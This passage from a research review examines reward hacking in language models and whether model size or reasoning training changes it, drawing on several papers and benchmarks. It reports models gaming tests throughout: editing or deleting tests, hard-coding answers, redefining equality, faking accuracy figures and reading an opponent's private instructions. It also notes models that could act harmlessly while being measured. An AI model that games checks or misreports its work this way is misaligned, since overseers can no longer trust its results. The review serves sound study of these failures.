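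A more basic limitation is that Pan and colleagues' agents received a number as their reward, with no explanation of its purpose. The experiment therefore doesn't test the main reason to expect larger language models to behave better, which is that they can read a request and infer what it leaves unstated, such as that no car should wait on a ramp forever.

### Language models trained on flawed rewards

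Later researchers have run similar experiments on language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts simple grid games that safety researchers originally built for reinforcement-learning agents. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe performance. Training on the visible reward reliably raised that reward but did not improve the hidden measure, and sometimes lowered it.

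Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models on competition programming problems and rewarded them according to an incomplete set of tests. The software that ran the tests had three loopholes. One let a program pass every comparison with the right answer by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured whether the programs worked.

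The share of flawed tests that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder passed rose to 86%. The share of complete tests it passed peaked at 49% after about 100 training steps and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs were hacks that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones.

Beigi and colleagues had noticed that larger models trained on flawed rewards began to reason explicitly about the reward and how to satisfy it, so they tracked what the 14-billion-parameter model could report about its own programs. It first got better at judging whether a program really solved the problem, then at predicting whether the flawed tests would accept it, and last at explaining how to exploit the difference. All three abilities improved before hacks became common. In one example, the model at first sorted a list honestly, but at step 40 it used the special object and treated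 this as a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote in its reasoning that the trick did not solve the problem but that it would submit the program anyway because the tests would accept it. More training had improved its understanding of the task without making it less likely to cheat. When the researchers closed some of the loopholes, the model switched to those that remained.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a third experiment, in which larger models exploited their rewards less, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. When the reward depended only on outcomes, training made the models worse on average, even at the largest size. Training with a reward that also took the answer into account improved them on average at every size. The largest model had the lowest rate of hacking, 11.9%, when it was trained with this second reward and clean data.

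Both observations about size are compatible with the three-factor formula. A larger model that reasons about the reward is probably better at finding loopholes, but it also solves more problems honestly. Which effect is stronger may depend on the task. When an honest solution is feasible and the loophole is easy to find, a larger model has less to gain from cheating. On very hard problems, its skill at finding loopholes could matter more. Neither experiment measured the factors separately, so this explanation is a guess.

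### Optimising against a learned reward

For most conversations, no program can check whether an answer is good, so developers often use a reward model. This second network learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can optimise such a score before its answers get worse.

The experiment would have needed far too many human judgements, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They treated each smaller model's score as the proxy and the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the true reward.

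One way to optimise the proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the reward model selected "A sponge" from 10 answers, but with 100 to choose from it selected a description of a tornado as a swirling cloud full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

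Single questions are erratic, but the average over many questions followed a smooth curve:

true reward = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's choices have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the harm builds up. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve gives:

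| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

The peak is at d = α / (2β), and its height is α² / (4β), so halving β doubles both. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar curve fitted best, with log d in place of the second d.

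They then varied the sizes of the two networks separately. Larger reward models were harder to exploit, and β fell smoothly as their size increased. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

The size of the model being optimised made much less difference. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. The researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner.

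This is limited evidence against a simple link between size and exploitation. Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes, one five times the other, and the models gave single answers instead of doing long tasks with tools. The researchers also thought these models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train on people's choices directly, without a separate reward model. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length, which again suggests that size can reduce some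 kinds of exploitation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of data. In their model, the gain in true reward can be no larger than

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once K is well above ln(pM), further optimisation can't help and may do harm. Because of the logarithm, doubling the useful amount of optimisation requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million if p is 1.

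To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew with the square root of ln(M), as predicted, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no errors. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact rate. The model that wrote the answers always had 4 billion parameters, so the experiment adds nothing to Gao and colleagues' brief comparison of model sizes.

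A developer who applies more optimisation without improving the reward should therefore expect more exploitation, whether or not the model is any larger.

### The effect of reasoning training

The experiments so far mostly measured agents on the same reward that had trained them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues instead tested finished models on new tasks. Their eight settings include the email assistant described earlier and the coding problems with an incorrect test, which come in an easy and a hard version. The others are:

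- **Customer service.** The model should send every customer a link for rating its performance. The measure is how much more often it leaves out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one.
- **Data entry.** The model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing. The checking program looks only at the format, so an invented summary passes.
- **Sales.** It is the last day of the quarter, and the valid sales fall short of the model's quota. The model can reach it only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's.
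- **Multiple choice.** In one setting, the prompt reveals that the grader will give the most points to a particular wrong answer. In the other, the model chooses between a bad action with a high reward and a good action with a low one.

The researchers made these loopholes easy to exploit so that they could compare models of very different ability. The loophole is fairly obvious in all eight settings, and in the data-entry task and the coding problems, a model can't earn full marks honestly. The tests therefore mostly measure one factor in the three-factor formula, the chance that a model uses a loophole it has found. They would not measure a strong model's ability to find subtle loopholes.

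Every model exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four open-weight models before and after reasoning training: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3. The rate of unintended solutions rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% of the rate before training.

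The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, whose first model had already been trained to imitate the written reasoning of QwQ-32B and R1. Averaged over the models, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings. It roughly quadrupled in the three coding settings (up 301%) but rose by 43% in the others. The reasoning training for all the models included mathematics and programming problems, which may explain the larger increase in the coding settings.

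The DeepSeek pair is the most informative about size because R1 and V3 are the same size, yet R1's rate of unintended solutions was 56% higher. R1 is also far better at long calculations, as the running-sum experiment showed. A model can therefore become more capable and more prone to unintended solutions without getting larger, and someone comparing released models could easily mistake this effect for an effect of size.

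Thaman compared V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from V3's base model. V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. One task was to build a machine-learning model in five steps and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, found that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures. R1-Zero wrote in its reasoning that it was prioritizing a valid submission under time pressure.

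The effect has the same direction in both comparisons, but its size differs greatly. The comparisons used different tasks, and Thaman notes that V3 and R1-Zero differ in all of their training after the base model, not only in whether it included reinforcement learning. His figures also come from a small sample of 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks per model.

It is uncertain why reasoning training has this effect. Models may have earned reward for exploiting flawed tests during training and carried the habit over to new tasks. They may also have learned a general style of persistent problem-solving that makes shortcuts more attractive. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart because they had no access to the training tasks or the models' attempts at them. Greater ability also had some effect. In data entry, for instance, some models without reasoning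 training made too little progress to reach the point where they could cheat.

### Thinking time and explicit instructions

If reasoning training makes models exploit more, longer reasoning might do so too, though it could also give a model time to reconsider a shortcut. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a weak increase in exploits with longer reasoning. All six models exploited more often at the high thinking-time setting than at the low one, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. OpenAI's models showed the largest increases.

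The effect of more thinking varied by model and setting. Every model had at least one setting in which more thinking reduced exploitation. With more thinking time, the two Claude models recorded invalid sales less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often. The Claude models' overall exploitation rates were at least as high with no written reasoning as with a lot of it.

The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt. One gave the model a way to quit an impossible task, such as a command to stop without submitting code. This greatly reduced exploitation by the OpenAI and xAI models but barely changed or slightly increased it in the others. It worked best in data entry, where the rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok, which fell to 7%.

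The other change was an explicit instruction not to use the loophole. Rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales task they dropped almost to zero, so the models could follow the rule and had used the loophole earlier either because they misunderstood the request or because nobody had forbidden it. In the coding problems, a similar instruction had only a small effect. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation there, because the models kept fitting their code to the incorrect test after the prompt told them not to.

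An instruction like this is also easier to write in an experiment than in ordinary use. The researchers knew which loophole each task contained, but a user who asks an agent to repair a checkout can't list every way the agent might make the tests pass without repairing anything.

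## Whether larger models fail consistently or at random

An agent that cheats on a test fails purposefully, and it will probably use the same loophole if it finds it again. An agent that loses track of its work is more likely to fail differently each time. How consistently a model fails is therefore a clue to how many of its failures are purposeful. Larger models might fail less often overall while a growing share of their failures come from exploiting loopholes.

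In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured consistency by running models on the same tasks many times. The title comes from an essay by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who suggested that AI systems might fail as people often do, through inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour, rather than by pursuing a single wrong goal.

### Bias and variance

The measurement uses a standard formula from statistics:

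error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its separate attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same error on every attempt, while a value near 1 means its errors have almost nothing in common.

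Suppose two models answer a question with four options, and each gets it wrong on 40% of attempts. When wrong, one always picks the same option, while the other picks the three wrong options equally often. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The squared distance between the correct answer and any wrong one is 1² + 1² = 2, so both models have an average error of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The repeating model's average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), which gives a bias² of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The scattering model's average answer is about (0.6, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13), which is closer to the correct answer.

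| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Scatters over three wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% |

The repeating model scores lower, as it should, but by less than one might expect. Variance still makes up most of its error because the model alternates between the right answer and the wrong one. By this measure, an agent that used the same loophole on 40% of its attempts and worked honestly on the rest would count as mostly inconsistent.

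Hägele and colleagues also used a version of the formula based on KL divergence, and the results were similar.

### The four kinds of task

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family in thinking mode, with at least 30 attempts per question. They also trained very small models of their own.

- **Multiple choice.** The questions came from GPQA and MMLU. Attempts differed in their random seed and in the sample questions included in the prompt.
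- **Coding.** In SWE-bench, an agent repairs faults in real software, and unit tests check the result. The researchers recorded which tests passed on each of 30 runs, so an agent that always failed the same tests had consistent errors.
- **Safety.** These questions ask a model about matters such as its own survival. On one about being disconnected, which the researchers chose as an extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.
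- **Imitating an optimiser.** Transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to copy a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking small steps downhill. Each then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias was the distance from the average end point to the bottom of the bowl, and variance was the scatter of the end points.

### Longer attempts and less consistent errors

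The clearest result is that errors were less consistent on questions that models reasoned about for longer and on coding tasks that took agents more actions. The small transformers also made less consistent errors as they took more steps. This finding is separate from the fall in accuracy over long tasks, because a model could make more errors and still repeat the same ones.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why their errors are less consistent when they reason for longer. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors were considerably less consistent in the longer one. The same was true of coding runs with more actions than usual for the task.

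*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can make almost any of them seem plausible. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than from anything that happens to a model as it thinks. The experiment can't rule this out, but it gives users a reason to expect less predictable errors from long attempts, whatever the cause.

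Unlike letting models ramble, giving them a higher thinking-time setting slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, perhaps because they had more chances to correct themselves. Averaging several answers helped much more. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the same reason, voting works well on occasional slips but not on a step that a model usually gets wrong in the same way.

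*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in ordinary business software, found the most variation between runs on complex tasks that involve several applications, where an early difference can affect every later step. On an expense reimbursement task, a Qwen agent scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. A Doubao agent scored 0.10 on all three of its runs, so failures on long tasks can also be consistent.

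### Mixed results on model size

Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions into groups by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on each group. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error.

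Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

In the imitation task, bias fell much faster than variance as the transformers got larger. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. But the largest of these transformers had only 5 million parameters, 200,000 times fewer than a trillion-parameter model. They also always chose the most likely next digit, so the variance came from the different starting points, not from chance differences between attempts.

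The paper's third piece of evidence is Sohl-Dickstein's survey, in which 11 people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and organisations. Some ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence, and those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The rankings are a few people's impressions, and those ranking coherence judged how well something pursues a single set of goals, not whether it repeats its errors.

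The best-known criticism is a LessWrong post by RobertM, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He objects to the abstract's claim that larger models are less coherent "in several settings", because consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. A co-author pointed out in reply that the survey and the imitation task both clearly link greater ability to less consistency. But neither measures the errors of a full-sized language model. For full-sized models, RobertM's description of the results as mixed is fairer than the abstract's emphasis, and the co-author agreed that the relationship is complex.

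### A ratio that rises while both parts fall

RobertM also objects to measuring error-incoherence as a ratio, because a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would score very high even though it rarely made mistakes.

The scoring of the coding tasks shows how this can happen. If an agent fails a particular unit test with probability q, its error on that test is q, its bias² is q² and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is 1 − q.

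| Chance of failing the test | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Between the last two rows, bias and variance both fall, but error-incoherence rises by 30 points. A larger model's errors could therefore look less consistent just because it succeeds more often. This doesn't have to happen across a whole benchmark, since a better model might always pass most tests and always fail the same few. Something like that seems to have happened with the easy MMLU questions.

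Error-incoherence rose with task length, and the same arithmetic makes this result more convincing. Models failed more often on longer tasks, which by itself would have lowered error-incoherence if the failures were spread evenly.

The co-author accepted that the measure does not show how often a model fails, but thought that RobertM's hypothetical model would still be good news, because if it did pursue a wrong goal, it would be less likely to pursue the same one in every copy of itself and at every moment. This is more reassuring when harm requires sustained effort than when one bad action, such as deleting a database, is enough.

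Repeated runs of other agents also show how much the result depends on a test's difficulty. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 12 every time, failed 63 every time and had mixed results on the other 12. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, on 32 programming scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16. The Sonnet agent's failures look systematic and GLM-5.1's look erratic, most likely because the majority of the 87 tasks were beyond the Sonnet agent's ability. These counts also don't show whether an agent failed a task in the same way each time.

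### Accidents and badly specified rewards

Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their blog post about the paper gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Hägele and colleagues still recommend more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. In the traffic simulation described earlier, an agent that failed to achieve the highest possible average speed would show the first kind of bias. The second kind exists because the objective was a high average speed, while the designers wanted short commutes. Hägele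 and colleagues expect variance and the first kind of bias to shrink towards zero as models become more capable. The second kind would eventually account for most of the error, because better learning can't remove it.

This is an argument, not a measurement, because the researchers believe that the rewards in their own tasks were not seriously flawed. The scoring would also have hidden many unintended solutions. On SWE-bench, the target is to pass every unit test, so a program that passed them by a trick would count as having no error. We therefore can't tell from the experiments what share of failures are unintended solutions, or whether that share grows with model size.

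### Wrong answers and wrong goals

RobertM also objects that a consistent error need not come from a wrong goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a large bias on that question, but it is only misinformed. Similarly, a small transformer that stops short of the bottom of the bowl lacks the ability to get there, and does not have a different goal. Bias might then fall with size only because larger models know more and calculate better.

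The co-author replied that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would consistently produce an outcome that nobody wanted, which would show up as bias. This is true only if the model acts on the goal during the test. RobertM notes that a deceptive model could behave harmlessly while researchers were measuring it.

David Johnston, another commenter, defended the paper in more detail. He argued that a system very good at achieving the wrong objective would usually find the best way to do so, and would therefore fail in the same way each time. Inconsistent failures are then some evidence that a model is not such a system, though Johnston called this evidence extremely weak. His argument also has exceptions. Beigi and colleagues' programming model had three loopholes available, and a model that used a different one each time would behave inconsistently while pursuing the same objective.

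In a second reply, the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The team later revised the blog post, and the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

### Longer training by reinforcement

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues studied models released earlier that year. Time horizons have since grown many times longer, probably in part because of more reinforcement learning on long tasks. RobertM points out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve very difficult problems over long periods, so the inconsistency of earlier models may be a poor guide to later ones.

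According to the co-author, this objection confuses the total amount of error with how that error divides between bias and variance. Companies train models to make fewer errors of every kind, and nothing in training favours removing variance before bias. A model trained until it made no errors would be a perfect optimiser but also perfectly aligned with its training goal.

The reply holds only if the training goal is the right one. When Beigi and colleagues rewarded a model for passing flawed tests, more training moved it closer to its training goal but eventually further from what the tests were meant to measure. Hägele and colleagues did not vary the amount of reinforcement learning, so their results can't show how it changes the balance between bias and variance. Researchers could find out by saving a model at several points during training on a flawed reward, giving each version 30 attempts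 at the same problems, and judging the attempts against a complete set of tests.

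## Benchmarks that count unintended solutions across models

Repeated runs can show whether an agent fails in the same way each time, but not how many of its failures are unintended solutions. Several recent benchmarks count these by giving a range of released models the same tasks, leaving a loophole open and recording how often each model uses it. The results appear to conflict. More capable models used loopholes more often on one benchmark, generally less often on two others, and about as often as weaker models on a fourth. The benchmarks differ in whether an agent can complete the task without the loophole, how hard that is, and what counts as an unintended solution.

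### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to reject 7. A correct function fails that test, so a program that passes every test must violate the instructions. The cheating rate is the share of tasks on which a model passes, so it can be measured without reading the code or guessing the model's intentions.

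Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds another that demands a different result for the same input. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the known correct fix or the unfixed code could pass. This left 349 tasks, and they added 103 shorter contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

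ImpossibleBench tested GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The agents could edit the tests, but the prompt forbade this and told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Models that scored higher on the original benchmark generally cheated more on the impossible version. The trend didn't hold among Anthropic's models, where Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7.

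The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. One altered test required two objects to be unequal at first and equal later, so o3 wrote code that changed the meaning of "equal" partway through the test.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects on how often models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. Letting agents give up and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but lowered Opus 4.1's rate much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also gave models a way to quit and saw a similar difference between developers.

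Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, object that many of these cheats consist of correcting a wrong test, which is arguably what a good programmer should do. In one case, Sonnet 3.7 found a test that contradicted how the programming language works, reversed it, and added a comment explaining why. It disobeyed an explicit instruction, but the resulting software was correct. The objection probably matters most for the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, because they mainly edited tests. It hardly applies to o3 changing the definition of equality, which would damage the software.

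EvilGenie also contains nine problems that its developers call ambiguous, because the tests reject some correct answers or contain errors. Some of these are almost impossible to solve honestly. GPT-5 copied expected answers into its program on four of the nine, Sonnet 4 on three and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two. On the altered LiveCodeBench problems, hard-coding rates were about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Sonnet 4. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to hard-code one of several correct answers than a plainly wrong one. The strict prompt on the altered problems is another likely reason for the difference.

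### Tasks with an honest solution

The other 145 problems in EvilGenie, first published in November 2025, are hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and all have honest solutions. The agent works for up to ten minutes in a folder that contains the problem, most of the test cases with their answers, and the program that runs the tests. It can copy the answers into its own program or edit the tests.

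Passing the tests does not show that an agent solved the problem as intended. To detect exploits, Gabor and colleagues kept some test cases hidden, checked whether the agent had changed the test files, and had language models judge the submitted program. A person then reviewed the flagged cases. The table shows the number of problems with each outcome for three commercial coding agents.

| Outcome | GPT-5 in Codex | Sonnet 4 in Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI |
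|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| Honest but incorrect | 31 | 51 | 54 |
| Hard-coded answers | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Modified the tests | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial shortcut | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Deleted the tests afterwards | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A partial shortcut is a method that works for many inputs without solving the problem, such as always returning 0 for large inputs because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues consider this undesirable but don't count it as reward hacking. By their definition, Sonnet 4 exploited 2% of the problems, but the figure rises to 23% if partial shortcuts are included.

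They then ran ten models in a single harness, including the newer GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Sonnet 3.7 stood out for exploiting the solvable problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the exploitation rate fell as the share of problems solved rose, reaching zero for Sonnet 4.5, but that trend rests on only four models. Across all ten models, there was no clear trend over time.

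*SpecBench* scores agents' work on 30 larger jobs, from a 1,500-line program that reads data files to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel, using two sets of tests. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden ones combine features that the instructions already require. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping results separately, and a hidden test would check grouping the results of a join. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the visible score minus the hidden score. One agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

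The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. They tested several models from other developers, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The average gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions, but even the strongest models had one. In Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the outer software chose which version of the program to develop further.

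But the gap is a poor measure of unintended solutions. Since the visible scores are all close to 100%, it is roughly the share of hidden tests that a program fails, and a program can fail them because the model tried to connect the features and did it badly. The researchers found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the gap came from features that didn't work together. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs, which its development tests had never covered. The smaller gaps of stronger models therefore mostly show that they write better software.

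At least one case was an unmistakable exploit. An agent in Codex, asked to write a C compiler, worked out the correct outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run (the harness) selected the table because it had the higher visible score, so the result was partly due to the harness.

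Language models used to detect cheating can also miss it. Gabor and colleagues found that the better judges made few mistakes on short contest programs. Zhong and colleagues gave similar judges known cheats, and the judges caught 86% to 89% of them on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, a judge accepted Opus 4.1's claim that it had kept the wrong behaviour for compatibility with older software. If more capable models also give more convincing excuses, a benchmark that relies on judges could show their cheating rate falling when it isn't.

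### What happens when tasks get harder

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text-based games so that software could detect when an agent used them. The agent plays by using a set of tools and can look around a simulated file system. In some games a file there contains the solution, and in others the game's source code has a bug. In Wordle, for instance, the player has to guess a secret five-letter word, but if the guess is too short, the game fills in the missing letters from the secret word. In two-player games, the agent can find and read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was negotiating how to split two dollars, it read those instructions and learned that its opponent needed only 50 cents.

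The researchers tested Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-Codex on three games with five difficulty levels each. They made the games harder by reducing the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, increasing the disks in Towers of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Each model played every level ten times. In most cases, the models used loopholes more often as the game got harder.

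*SpecBench* also shows larger gaps on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grows by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. However, length predicts the gap only weakly (R² = 0.21), and larger programs also leave more room for honest mistakes.

By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible tasks when the original versions were easier. They point out that on a difficult SWE-bench task, an agent may have to understand a large body of code even to take a shortcut.

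These findings are compatible because difficulty affects honest work and cheating separately. Allowing fewer guesses in Wordle makes honest play less likely to succeed but leaves the solution file just as easy to find, so cheating becomes more attractive. On an impossible task, honest work fails no matter how easy the original task was, so a more complicated program only makes cheating harder.

Roth and colleagues also varied only how hard the loophole was to exploit. When the prompt revealed where the Wordle solution was, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read it every time. When they had to look for it, they never did, even if that only meant listing the files in their current folder. The other three models found it more often, but their rates fell as the researchers buried it deeper or encrypted it. A rate of zero can therefore mean that a model didn't look for the loophole, not that it would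 have refused to use it.

### Exploits that recur

Agents on long jobs may encounter the same loophole many times. Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. The models that found the hidden solution often did so only after several games, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again, a behaviour the researchers call "addictive".

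A simpler explanation is that the agent now knows where the solution is. It has to find the file only once, and in later games it only has to decide whether to use it. The experiment can't distinguish this from a change in the model's willingness to use it. A model might also imitate its own past behaviour, as models did with their wrong totals in the running-sum task. In either case, one discovery can affect all the work that follows, and a benchmark of short, separate tasks would not detect this.

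More working time can also lead to more exploitation. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench*, agents repeatedly revised GPU programs. Many revisions made a program faster in isolation but didn't speed up the larger system that used it. The share of tasks with a faster program exceeded the share with a faster overall system by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100.

### Why the trends disagree

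One possible explanation is that more capable models have less need for loopholes, but only on tasks they can solve as intended. The table compares the benchmarks on these points.

| Benchmark | Honest success possible | Rate as ability rises | Rate as tasks get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | No | Rises overall, but newer Claude models have lower rates | Falls |
| EvilGenie | On 145 problems and some of the other nine | Falls among Anthropic's reasoning models | Not tested |
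| SpecBench | Yes | Falls, though the measure includes honest failures | Rises |
| Hack-Verifiable Environments | Yes, but sometimes unlikely | No clear trend | Rises in most cases |

The explanation fits *SpecBench* best, but only because its gap largely measures how well the programs work. EvilGenie allows a better test. If two agents differed only in how often they failed to solve problems honestly, they should exploit the same share of those problems. GPT-5 failed to solve 33 of the 145 problems honestly and hard-coded answers on one of them (3%). Sonnet 4 failed on 84 and hard-coded answers on three (4%). Those shares are close, though they come from only four cases. But GPT-5 used a partial shortcut on one of its 33 problems and Sonnet 4 on 30 of its 84, a difference that can't be explained by how often each failed to find an honest solution.

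Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones also had lower rates on the nine ambiguous problems, even though greater skill is little help when the tests accept only an arbitrary answer. If the decline is real, the newer models must have become less willing to use the loophole, probably because Anthropic changed their training. With so few problems, the decline could also be chance.

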